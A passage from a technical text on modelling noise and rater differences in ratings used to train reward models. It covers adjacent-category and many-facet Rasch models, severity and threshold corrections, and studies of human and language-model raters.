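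The random column is a weak baseline, however, because real grades are not spread evenly. Someone who ignored the clips and picked at random from 6 to 10 would repeat the same score 20% of the time, come within one point 52% of the time and come within two points 76% of the time, not far below the workers' figures. A person who said "good" to a random 86% of clips would agree with themselves 76% of the time. Yu and colleagues report that most workers gave a balanced range of scores, so few can have answered this way. The correlation between a worker's two sets of grades is a better check, because it is close to zero for someone who ignores the clips.

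Some workers also changed their standard between the two halves, which lowered agreement but was not random error. But every clip followed the same clip both times, so any influence of the previous clip was probably similar in both halves and did not lower agreement. A random order in the second half would have exposed that influence.

### Low agreement can go with informative grades

A rater who rarely repeats the exact grade may still be useful. For example, the adjacent-category model might have grades from 0 to 4, discrimination a = 2, and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A clip of quality 0.5 then gets grades 2 and 3 with probability 0.44 each, grades 1 and 4 with probability 0.06 each, and grade 0 with probability 0.001. Two independent grades of this clip match only 39% of the time but are within one point of each other 89% of the time.

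Suppose the same rater grades a second clip that is better by one unit, the distance between neighbouring thresholds. With one grade per clip, the better clip gets the higher grade 68% of the time and the lower grade 6% of the time, and the two tie otherwise.

Changing only the discrimination gives these figures for the first clip:

| Discrimination a | Same grade | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
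| 0 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 63% |
| 1 | 29% | 75% |
| 2 | 39% | 89% |
| 4 | 48% | 98% |

Exact agreement on this clip cannot rise above 50%, however careful the rater is, because the clip is on the threshold between grades 2 and 3. A builder should therefore record how far apart the two grades are, as well as whether they match.

### Three forms of noise

The model above has *constant discrimination*, meaning that one value of *a* applies to every rater and every clip. Mistakes are then mostly small and more common near a threshold.

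Noise can also vary. A distracted rater needs a lower a than an attentive one, so the model can give each rater j a separate value aⱼ. Clips differ too. A runner who stumbles and recovers in the last half second is harder to grade than one who lies still. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, built a model of this kind for yes/no ratings, in which each item has a true answer. The probability that rater j gets item i right is

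λᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) × logistic[δᵢ(αⱼ − βᵢ)]

where αⱼ is the rater's ability, βᵢ the item's difficulty, δᵢ the item's discrimination and λᵢ the chance of guessing correctly. (Ability takes one value for items whose true answer is yes and another for those whose true answer is no.) With α = 2, δ = 1 and λ = 0.2, a rater is right 90% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 60% of the time on an item of difficulty 2. Han and colleagues fitted versions of the model to dentists' readings of X-rays and to online workers' judgements about pairs of sentences. Only versions that included item difficulty, and separate rater accuracies for the two true answers, reproduced the patterns in the data.

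A clip of a runner has no true answer of this sort, but the result suggests that clips will differ in how noisily people grade them. Estimating this takes several raters per clip and several clips per rater. The noise comes from the rater if one person grades inconsistently on many clips that others grade steadily, and from the clip if many people grade it inconsistently. With a single grade per clip, a builder can at most let the noise depend on something measurable, such as the clip's length.

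The third form is the *careless answer*, a grade that has nothing to do with the clip because the rater looked away or pressed the wrong button. Han and colleagues call a rater "spammy" if all of the person's answers are like this. For someone who is careless only now and then, a mixture works better:

P(i) = (1 − ε) × P_model(i) + ε × g(i)

Here ε is the share of careless answers and g(i) is the probability that a careless answer is grade i, for example 0.2 for each of five grades. Suppose the better clip above, with quality 1.5, gets a 0. Under the plain model, this grade has a probability of about 0.000003 and adds 12.8 to the cross-entropy loss. Under the mixture with ε = 0.05, it has a probability of 0.01 and adds 4.6. The grade is also almost certainly careless under the mixture, so it barely changes the clip's predicted return.

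Low discrimination produces many small misses, while carelessness produces a few large ones. The workers who scored from 0 to 10 show signs of both. If their errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, 21% of repeated scores would match exactly, 58% would be within one point and 82% within two. The 58% matches what was observed, but the workers had more exact matches (25%) and more misses of three points or more. If one score in six were random and the others had an error of about 0.9 points, the three figures would be roughly 23%, 60% and 78%, which is closer. But a group that mixes steady and erratic workers would produce a similar pattern, as would changes of standard, so we cannot work out from these averages how many answers were careless without looking at each worker's misses separately.

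### Noise is only measurable relative to quality

The discrimination a has no meaning on its own. Multiply every return and every threshold by some positive number c, and divide a by c:

(a/c)(cR − cbᵢ) = a(R − bᵢ)

Multiplying every return by a constant c and dividing every rater's discrimination a by c leaves all the rating probabilities unchanged. Data therefore canndistinguish a rater with a = 2 and returns between −2 and 2 from one with a = 0.2 and returns between −20 and 20. The builder has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average rater's discrimination to 1 or by giving the returns a standard deviation of 1 over a chosen set of clips. The ratio between two raters' discriminations can be estimated whatever the scale, because c cancels. A penalty on large network weights also fixes the scale, since it pushes returns down and a up, but then the size of a reflects the penalty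 rather than the rater.

For the same reason, a rater's reliability depends on the clips. A common measure is the share of the variance in grades that comes from quality:

reliability = quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Suppose a rater's error has a standard deviation of 1.3 points throughout training. Early on, when quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability is 4 / (4 + 1.69) = 0.70. Late in training, when all the runs are competent and the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 0.7, reliability is 0.49 / (0.49 + 1.69) = 0.22, even though the rater hasn't become any worse. A builder who compares reliability across stages or projects therefore needs to know how much the quality of the clips varied in each.

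We also need repeated grades to separate noise from quality. With one grade per clip, a large enough network can fit each mistake as if it were a real difference in quality, and the fitted noise shrinks towards zero. If two grades of the same clip differ, the network cannot fit both exactly. If we treat grades as numbers and the rater's standard hasn't shifted, we can estimate the error in one grade by dividing the standard deviation of the differences between first and second grades by √2.

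### Averaging, and losses that tolerate mistakes

Averaging k independent grades of a clip divides the standard deviation of the error by √k, so four grades reduce 1.3 points to 0.65. If a single grade has reliability ρ, the average has

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Grading each clip four times would raise the late-training reliability given above from 0.22 to 0.54. However, averaging one rater's repeated grades does not remove the effects of that rater's severity and taste, and a rater who remembers the first grade may repeat it. Giving the response model all the grades is also better than giving it their average, because a model of whole grades cannot assign a probability to a 2.5. Han and colleagues make a similar point about yes/no labels: training on the estimated probabilities works better than training on the majority vote, which discards the uncertainty.

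Other methods take one grade per clip and limit the effect of a bad grade. Luu and colleagues needed to do this for ERL-VLM, their method for training agents on ratings from Gemini, because a vision-language model can misdescribe the images. They prompt Gemini to analyse the behaviour before rating it. They chose ratings over comparisons partly because vision-language models, when shown two equally bad clips, often generate a made-up reason why one is better.

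Besides the absolute-error loss described in the previous section, Luu and colleagues tried *label smoothing*, which replaces the observed grade with a slightly uncertain one. With three grades and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the observed grade gets a target probability of 0.93 and the others 0.03 each. This did not help on a drawer-opening task, and they suggest the reason is that the true rate of wrong labels is hard to guess. Another reason may be that smoothing softens every label equally, so a wildly wrong label still affects the fit much more than a plausible one. Absolute error and the careless-answer mixture both reduce the influence of wildly wrong labels.

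This protection matters more because they balance the training batches, giving rare grades more weight. Suppose 990 of 1,000 clips are bad and 10 are good, and the rater wrongly calls 1% of the bad ones good. About half of the "good" labels are then wrong. These wrong labels make up 1% of the data, but about a quarter of the training signal if both grades get equal weight. Balancing also distorts the predicted rating probabilities, because the model learns from grades in different proportions from those the rater gives.

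With absolute error and balanced batches, ERL-VLM beat the other methods based on vision-language models in six of seven groups of simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, it opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for an agent trained on a simple success signal. Asking Gemini for four grades instead of two or three worsened results on both tasks where Luu and colleagues tested it, probably because its ratings became less consistent. None of these remedies corrects an error that Gemini makes every time, such as always mistaking a half-open drawer for an open one.

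### Trusting large gaps more than small ones

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, turn scores into comparisons, and put more trust in a comparison when the scores are far apart. A person scores complete episodes from 0 to 10, and the method then compares pairs of them. Normally the training target says that the higher-scored episode is better with probability 1. Liu and colleagues lower this to 1 − α/2, where

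α = 1 / (|sᵢ − sⱼ| + λ)²

and sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores. They set λ = 2. A one-point gap then gives a target of 0.94, and an eight-point gap gives 0.995.

The paper states that the target approaches 0.5 for similar scores, but with λ = 2 it falls only to 0.875 as the gap shrinks to zero. That is too high for the noise in the paper's own tests. In the noisier test, the error in a score had a variance of 0.8, so a one-point gap has the right sign about 79% of the time (if all true gaps are equally likely beforehand). With the error of 1.3 points estimated above for Yu and colleagues' workers, it has the right sign about 71% of the time. A builder who has measured the noise can use such probabilities directly as the targets.

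Even so, the adaptive targets helped in simulation. Liu and colleagues added normal errors to scores computed from the true return and rounded the results to half points. With an error variance of 0.4 (a standard deviation of 0.63 points), the adaptive targets beat both hard targets and fixed smoothing on two tasks, a simulated runner and a button-pressing arm. With a variance of 0.8 (a standard deviation of 0.89 points), they were best only for the arm. Both standard deviations are below 1.3 points, although scores for whole episodes may be less noisy than scores for three-second clips.

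They also tried the method with a few real users (the paper says two in one place and four in another), who trained a good button-pressing policy with about 300 scores. The interface may have mattered as much as the formula. It showed users four earlier episodes with their scores, and let them revise those scores and skip difficult cases. These features take little effort to add and reduce noise while users are scoring. But two of the four episodes were those with the closest predicted returns, so the current reward model influenced which examples users compared against. Anyone measuring noise should hide the earlier scores, or raters will seem more consistent than they are when they score an episode again.

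### Re-scaling grades with STEADY

Yu and colleagues' own remedy, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), converts scores into positive and negative feedback of varying strength. It works as follows.

1. It collects the first 20 scores and puts those above their average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it where it leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group. When the groups don't overlap, this is just the difference between their averages.
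3. It gives the score a weight, which the paper calls a confidence degree, based on where the score lies in its group.
4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, it moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group, unless the new score is itself the extreme one.
5. It multiplies the weight by +1 or −1 and passes the result to the learning algorithm in place of the score.

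To weight a score, let A be the share of its own group's scores that lie between the two group averages, and B the share that lie between its own group's average and the score. The weight is 1 − A + B if the score is on the same side of its group's average as the other group's average, and 1 + A + B if it is on the opposite side.

If the positive scores are roughly normal with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the negative scores average 3, then A is about 0.5. A score of 9 gets a weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.34 = 1.84. A 7 gets 1 − 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84, and a 6 gets 0.98. The 6 therefore counts for more than the 7, although it is closer to the negative group, which looks like the result of a sign error in the printed formula. With 1 + A − B instead, a 7 gets 1.16 and a 6 gets 1.02, and the weight changes smoothly on either side of the average.

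Step 2 also has a side effect. Borderline scores tend to join whichever group is already larger, because adding a score to a large group hardly moves its average. With 80 positive and 20 negative scores in the example, a 5 joins the positive group, even though it is nearer to 3 than to 8.

STEADY adapts to how each person uses the scale, so it can treat a 6 as praise from one worker and criticism from another. This helped the robot learn, as a later section describes. But STEADY uses only the scores, not the clips, so it cannot detect a mistaken rating. A careless 1 for a perfect movement becomes strongly negative feedback. STEADY also always splits the ratings into two groups, so if every run is good, the least good ones still count as failures.

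### Does simulated noise resemble people's?

Most evidence about how much noise a reward model can tolerate comes from simulated raters. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, generated ratings from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of true returns into ten equal intervals. They then drew each noisy rating from a normal distribution centred on the correct one and cut off at 1 and 10, with a standard deviation of 10β. (The formula in the main text, read literally, adds between 1 and 10 points to every rating. The appendix describes the procedure given here.)

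As β rose, the learned rewards correlated less with the true ones, and the drop was larger for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions of typical states and actions. Yet the agents often learned surprisingly well, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance. Metz and colleagues suggest that such noise acts like label smoothing.

Human noise may still be harmful when there are few ratings. Each dataset had 10,000 clips, which would take one person about twelve hours to rate at the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured. Independent errors largely cancel out over that many clips, but much more error remains with only a few hundred ratings.

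The cut-off at the ends of the scale also pulls the simulated rater's average ratings towards the middle, which we would call centrality in a person. With β = 0.5, a clip that deserves a 1 gets 4.4 on average, and a clip that deserves a 10 gets 6.6. At β = 0.1, these averages are 1.8 and 9.2, and the standard deviation is 1 point, closer to the 1.3 estimated from Yu and colleagues' workers.

The simulation's omissions probably matter more than the size of its errors. Every simulated rater is equally noisy, none stops paying attention, and no error depends on the one before. Real people's errors can persist across clips, and these persistent errors don't cancel out. Metz and colleagues call their assumptions simple and recommend fitting the noise to measurements of real people. They also warn that, for comparisons, their method may underestimate errors from misclicks and misunderstandings.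 A more realistic test would resample the errors from a repeat-rating study like Yu and colleagues', keeping each worker's errors together and in order.

### Ratings of language-model agents

People now also grade agents built on language models, whose behaviour is a transcript of messages and actions rather than a video. Very few studies of these agents ask the same person to grade the same output twice. One that did is *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026). Five experts judged 30 outputs of a drug-discovery agent on four dimensions, choosing from three labels for each, and five of the outputs appeared twice. The experts gave the same label both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

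Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. So the experts were fairly consistent, though the figure comes from only 100 pairs of labels.

Raters may be less consistent when more time passes between repeat judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out of their model tests. The study had no same-day repeat, so we can't tell how much the delay contributed, and it used comparisons rather than ratings.

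The other studies compare different people, so their figures include differences in severity and taste as well as noise. Agreement is highest when the question is narrow and the raters are trained. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), pairs of experts labelled each step of an agent's work and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. The experts had passed a proficiency test, but they also saw the same model-written reference material, which may have made their answers more similar. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 complete agent traces and agreed at a rate of about 0.70 on one part of the data and 0.67 on the other.

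Online workers did much worse in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where two raters judged each of 53 conversations between agents. The raters agreed on 68% of questions about which forms of influence occurred (kappa 0.27), and on 76% of questions about whether an automatic scorer's findings were correct (kappa 0.14). Kappa is lower on the second task despite the higher agreement because one answer must have been much more common. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would give about 72% agreement on that task, compared with 56% on the first.

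The wording of a dimension can matter as much as the choice of raters. Granqvist and colleagues' five experts agreed well on whether an output was complete (kappa 0.63), but much less on relevance, clarity and staying within scope (0.12 to 0.27). Pooling all four dimensions gave 0.54, which hides the low agreement on the other three. One expert marked 1 of the 30 outputs as falling short of the agent's intended scope, while another marked 13. Repeating such ratings would not help much, because the experts were reading the instructions differently.

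Averaging several raters' scores can compensate for a scale's low reliability, but not for very low reliability. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated transcripts of simulated counselling sessions between AI systems. Across five scales, reliability ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 for a single expert's rating and from 0.30 to 0.84 for an average of 15 experts. But each transcript had only 8 to 10 raters. For a scale with a single-rater reliability of 0.20, the averaging formula above gives about 0.69 with nine raters, not the 0.79 reported for 15. Reaching 0.70 takes seven raters if single-rater reliability is 0.25, and about 75 if it is 0.03.

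Adding raters makes scores more reliable, but modelling can sometimes reduce the noise without more raters. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the reliability of a consultation's overall score was 0.57 with one rater and 0.73 with two. The raters agreed more closely on which consultations were better than on the scores themselves, so part of their disagreement came from some raters scoring more harshly than others. A model can estimate that difference in severity and subtract it.

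## Modelling differences in how raters use the scale

People who grade the same behaviour rarely give the same set of grades. In Yu and colleagues' study, the average worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other workers. The test used mainly detects whether one person's scores are generally higher than another's. It can miss differences when one person keeps to the middle of the scale and the other favours the ends, so the true percentage may be higher. The test also doesn't measure how large the differences are, and with so many scores per person, even a small shift can be statistically significant.

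The differences grow when people also choose the scale, as Kharyal and colleagues' eight participants did. They used between 4 and 12 grades, a little over six on average, so a 3 could be one person's top grade and another's grade for a poor run. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate reward functions for each participant, from 100 ratings each. Combining several people's ratings into one reward function requires a model of how each person uses the scale.

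### Severity, thresholds and discrimination

We can build that model from the adjacent-category model of the earlier sections, log [P(i) / P(i−1)] = a(R − bᵢ), by letting its parts differ between raters. First, each rater j gets a severity sⱼ, which we subtract from the quality. Next, each rater gets a personal set of thresholds bⱼᵢ, and finally a personal discrimination aⱼ:

log [P(i) / P(i−1)] = aⱼ(R − sⱼ − bⱼᵢ)

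Adding 1 to a rater's severity and subtracting 1 from all of that rater's thresholds doesn't change the formula's predictions, so we need conventions to fix these values. A simple choice is to make each rater's thresholds average zero and to make severity average zero across raters. Then sⱼ describes where a rater's thresholds lie as a whole, and bⱼᵢ describes how they are spaced. Raters may also have different numbers of thresholds, so the model can combine ratings from a four-grade scale and a twelve-grade one without first converting both to five grades.

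A many-facet Rasch model is this formula with the same discrimination for every rater. Its simplest version also gives all raters the same thresholds, so that they differ only in severity. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that Rasch practitioners treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to change the model. Someone who mainly wants good predictions can let the discrimination vary.

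Severity has the simplest effect. A rater with severity 1 rates a clip of quality 1.5 the way the average rater rates a clip of quality 0.5.

The spacing of the thresholds determines centrality and extremity. To see why, take three neighbouring grades and subtract the formula for the lower pair from the formula for the upper pair (leaving out the subscript for the rater):

log [P(i+1) / P(i)] − log [P(i) / P(i−1)] = −a(bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ)

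Quality and severity cancel, and the left side equals the logarithm of P(i−1) × P(i+1) / P(i)², which compares the neighbours of grade i with grade i itself. With a = 2, that ratio is e⁻², or 0.14, when the thresholds are one unit apart, and e⁻⁴, or 0.02, when they are two units apart. Widening the gap around a grade therefore makes it more common relative to its neighbours, whatever the clip. The lowest and highest grades have a threshold on only one side, so when all the gaps widen, those two grades become less common and the grades in between more common, which is centrality. Narrowing the gaps produces extremity.

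Discrimination determines how fast a rater's grades rise with quality and how much they scatter. The table gives each rater's average grade, from 0 to 4, for a poor, a middling and a good clip. The average rater has discrimination a = 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the others each differ from this rater in one respect.

| Rater | Quality −1.5 | Quality 0 | Quality 1.5 | Standard deviation of repeated grades at quality 0 |
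|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Severe (s = 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Central (thresholds twice as far apart) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Extreme (thresholds half as far apart) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Noisy (a = 0.5) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

The central rater repeats grades reliably, so the difference between a 2 and a 3 from this rater is informative about the clip. The noisy rater may well give the same clip a 2 on one viewing and a 3 on another. The two raters have almost the same averages, so a builder who looked only at those would treat them alike.

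### Two raters and two agents

Suppose two agents both produce clips of quality 0.5. The average rater grades the first agent, and the rater with severity 1 grades the second. The first agent's grades average 2.5 and the second's average 1.5 (3.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). The agents appear to be a whole grade apart, and collecting more ratings in the same way makes us more confident in this false difference.

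If each rater grades a different agent, the rater model cannot distinguish a harsh rater from a bad agent, because severity 1 with quality 0.5 predicts the same grades as severity 0 with quality −0.5. The rating plan therefore needs to include some clips that both raters grade. A shared reward function provides a weaker link between the raters, because it has to assign similar returns to similar clips whoever graded them. But if the two agents move differently, a flexible network can learn to assign low returns to the second agent's style, even when the low grades came from a harsh rater.

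The effect of severity also varies along the scale. In this example, it lowers grades by one in the middle of the scale. For an excellent clip of quality 3, the average rater's grades average 3.95 and the severe rater's 3.71, a difference of about a quarter of a grade, because both are already close to the top.

### Cheaper corrections

Many projects skip the rater model and adjust the grades directly. The easiest adjustment is to subtract each rater's average grade. This removes the artificial gap between the two equal agents above, but it would also remove a real gap. Suppose two average raters grade the same agent, one early in training, when the clips have quality −1, and the other later, when the clips have quality 1. Their grades average 1.0 and 3.0. After the subtraction both average zero, which hides a real improvement of two grades.

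Standardising also divides by the standard deviation of each rater's grades, which helps with raters who keep to the middle or the ends of the scale. It does harm when raters saw different ranges of quality. If a rater watched only middling runs, all of quality 0, their grades might have a standard deviation of 0.7, all of it noise. Standardising scales up that noise so that it counts as much as another rater's distinction between a fall and a sprint.

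A third option is to apply White and colleagues' boundary method to each rater separately, so that each rater's boundaries divide their clips in the same proportions as their grades. This works with any spacing of the thresholds, but it keeps only the order of clips within each rater's set. If the predicted returns of all the clips one rater saw went up by 5, that rater's boundaries would also go up by 5 and the loss would stay the same (as long as the method doesn't rescale the returns). The grades therefore provide no direct evidence on whether one rater's clips were better than another's. A simpler version replaces each grade with its percentile among the rater's own grades, but this is worse because it forces every rater's clips to look equally good on average.

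All three shortcuts are reasonable if every rater grades a large random sample of clips from all stages of training. With small samples, a rater's average depends partly on which clips they happened to get. If grades vary between clips with a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 20 random clips has a standard error of 0.27 grades, and subtracting the rater's average removes this chance variation as if it were severity.

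Comparing scores with a worker's own average can work poorly when the clips are not a random sample, as Yu and colleagues' training experiment suggests. They trained a separate controller for the robot arm on each worker's feedback and compared several ways of processing scores from 0 to 10. One method counted scores above 5 as "good" and the rest as "bad", while another used the worker's average over a window of 20 scores as the cutoff. The moving average adapts to each worker, but controllers trained with it earned about one point less return, on a range from −50 to 14. A likely reason is that the clips followed the robot's attempts in order. Most moves in a successful attempt are good, but a moving average still marks many of them as bad.

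Adapting to the worker did help when the method used more than the most recent scores. STEADY, the rescaling method described in the previous section, beat the fixed cut-off by 5.0 points, the moving average by 6.1, and controllers trained on the other workers' "good" or "bad" answers by 4.2.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that more complex corrections weren't always better for scores that language models had given to student essays. The study estimated each correction from 100 essays with human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and tested it on other essays. Without correction, the root-mean-square error was 191 points. Subtracting a constant reduced it to 160 and a straight-line adjustment reduced it to 154, though the study could not reliably separate those two. Matching percentiles reduced it only to 178, because the method fitted chance features of the 100 essays.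 Subtracting a constant estimated from just ten essays reduced the error to 167.

These corrections were estimated against human scores for the same essays, so they did not require the models to have seen essays of equal quality. Most of the error remained, because correcting for severity cannot remove disagreements about particular essays. Severity also sometimes varied with essay quality. On two of four English essay tasks, the models were relatively harsher on the better essays. On another they were relatively harsher on the worse ones, and the fourth showed no such pattern.

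### Raters with few ratings

With five grades, the full model has five parameters per rater: a severity, a discrimination and three that describe the spacing of the thresholds. A dozen graded clips are too few to estimate all five. If the rater has never given a 4, for example, the best-fitting top threshold is infinitely high, and the model predicts that the rater will never give one.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each rater's parameters towards the group's by an amount that depends on how much that rater has graded. For severity, suppose that severities vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 grades, and that a single grade scatters around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.7. After n grades, the estimate is approximately

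severity = [n / (n + 0.7²/0.5²)] × (average shortfall of the rater's grades)

where the shortfall is the grade an average rater would be expected to give minus the grade this rater gave. The fraction 0.7²/0.5² is about 2. If a new rater's first two grades fall one grade short on average, the estimated severity is therefore 0.5. If the shortfall is still one grade after 20 clips, the estimate rises to 0.91.

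In the full model, adding a penalty to the loss for each rater's distance from the group has the same effect, and is equivalent to assuming that the raters' parameters follow a normal distribution. The thresholds need a stronger pull toward the group than severity does, because every grade helps estimate severity, but only clips near a threshold help much in locating it. A simpler version multiplies the group's thresholds by one number per rater, above 1 for central raters and below 1 for extreme ones. Shrinkage corrects too little for a truly unusual rater with few ratings.

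Recommender systems have the same problem on a much larger scale, and many of their users have rated only a handful of films. Koren and Sill (2011), in *OrdRec*, used an ordinal model to predict how likely each user is to give each possible rating. In a later paper, *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, they point out that treating ratings as ordered labels allows users to have different internal scoring scales. They also say their framework can wrap most existing recommendation algorithms, including those designed for numerical ratings. Similarly, a reward learner can keep its reward network unchanged and add a small layer of thresholds for each rater to convert the return into rating probabilities. If that layer uses the cumulative model, it can keep the cut-points in order by learning the first one and the logarithms of the gaps between successive cut-points.

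Once each rater has a set of thresholds, the builder can also calculate what rating an average rater would have given. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) did this for veterinary experts who rated, from 1 to 5, how much harm a claim could do if it were wrong. Three experts rated each of about 4,000 claims and agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the fitted many-facet Rasch model, the experts had similar severities but quite different thresholds. Kartáč and colleagues averaged the thresholds across experts and used the averages to calculate an expected rating for each claim.

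An expected rating is an average over the possible grades, so it should not be read as a grade itself. In one example, a claim with an expected rating of 3.43 had an even chance of getting a 4 or a 5, which rounding to 3 would hide. For the same reason, a builder who needs to flag the worst clips should use the probability of a low grade rather than the expected rating.

### A correction that changed the rankings

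In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in different ways, human writers, and the first three sentences of each article. Fifteen trained raters scored them from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Where two raters scored the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s, even though two raters gave exactly the same factual accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

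The raters differed noticeably. Three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe, and one of the severe raters, number 10, also kept strongly to the middle of the scale. (The paper links centrality to closely spaced thresholds in one place and to widely spread ones in another. The derivation above shows that the second is correct.)

Adjusting for differences between raters changed the ranking of the summary sources. By average score, the best language model was T5, which was trained on example summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the models, because lenient raters made some look strong, while raters who were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale made others look weak.

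The design gives reason to doubt that conclusion. The paper fits a separate model to each source's summaries, and each model needs its own convention for where zero lies. If each model sets the average severity of its raters to zero, a source graded only by severe raters still looks bad after the adjustment. If each model sets the average quality to zero, all the sources come out equal. Under either convention, the quality estimates of two sources don't share a zero. The paper warns against comparing estimates between scoring methods, but the same problem affects comparisons between sources within the adjusted scores.

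Most of the raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A rater's severity then affects every source about equally and largely cancels out of the raw averages, so correcting for it should not change the order much. Some of the reordering may come from differences in centrality, which cancel less completely. But the separate fits could produce such changes on their own. They also had little data, about 330 ratings per source, or 22 per rater, from which to estimate six thresholds for each rater. Even if every rating included scores on all four dimensions, there would be little data on the low grades, which most raters seldom used.

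Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the source as a term in a joint model but could not estimate it, probably because each summary belongs to only one source. Raising a source's effect by 1 and lowering the quality of all its summaries by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. A joint model can compare sources without that term. It can estimate one severity per rater from all the data and a quality for every summary, and the sources can then be compared by the average quality of their summaries. To compare versions of a runner in the same way, the builder should fit all versions together and then average the qualities of each version's clips.

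Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The study is useful for showing how to find a rater like number 10, whose scores a project manager would want to look at, but it doesn't establish which model wrote the best summaries.

### Language models on the human scale

Language models now do much of this grading, and several studies from 2026 measure them with the same tools. Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the severity and thresholds of nine language models. All nine had lower severity than the median person. Because high ratings here mean hateful, the models called comments hateful more readily.

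A single severity value did not describe each model well, though. When the researchers added a correction for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 corrections were significant. The models were more likely to label a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but generally less likely to agree that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Their severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. For example, every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected. Adjusting each model's ratings by its overall severity would not remove these differences.

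In Sunkavalli's study, twelve language models gave the same essays average scores that differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. But their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect a correlation. Choosing between these models by correlation would therefore miss the largest difference between them. On the English essays, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between two trained human raters.

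Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 language models, all of whom had judged the same 1,600 news summaries. After adjustment for rater severity, the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, or 0.69 with just the three expert raters and the seven larger language models. The cases that were hard for people, where judgements remained far from the Rasch model's predictions, were mostly not the ones that were hard for language models (a correlation of 0.15, and 0.09 for the experts and larger models). Putting language models and people on one severity scale therefore makes their average grades comparable, but it doesn't make language models interchangeable with people on individual cases.

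### When raters disagree about what is good

The rater model assumes that everyone perceives the same quality R and differs only in how they report it. This limits the disagreements it can describe. In the adjacent-category model, the slope of the average grade is

d(average grade) / dR = aⱼ × (variance of the grade)

which is positive for every rater with positive discrimination. Severity, thresholds and discrimination can shift, bend or flatten the relation between quality and grade, but can never turn it round. If one rater reliably grades clip A above clip B, and another reliably grades B above A, no setting of these parameters fits both. They disagree about what is good.

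People do disagree in this way, even when a task has an agreed goal. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only three cards out of twelve that satisfied a rule on four features (number, shape, colour and fill). Everyone saw the same attempts. A failed attempt could earn partial credit for including some of the right cards or for satisfying the rule on some of the features.

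Georgiou and colleagues fitted an equation to each person's scores with these two factors as predictors. The equations explained 84% of the variance on average, so most people scored quite consistently. Only the features were significant for seven people, only the cards for nine, and both for the other 20. Each person scored 34 attempts, so a factor that was not significant may still have had some weight. Someone who counts cards prefers an attempt with two of the right cards that breaks the rule on every feature to one with none of the right cards that satisfies the rule on three features. Someone who counts features prefers the second attempt, so the difference between these two people is not one of severity.

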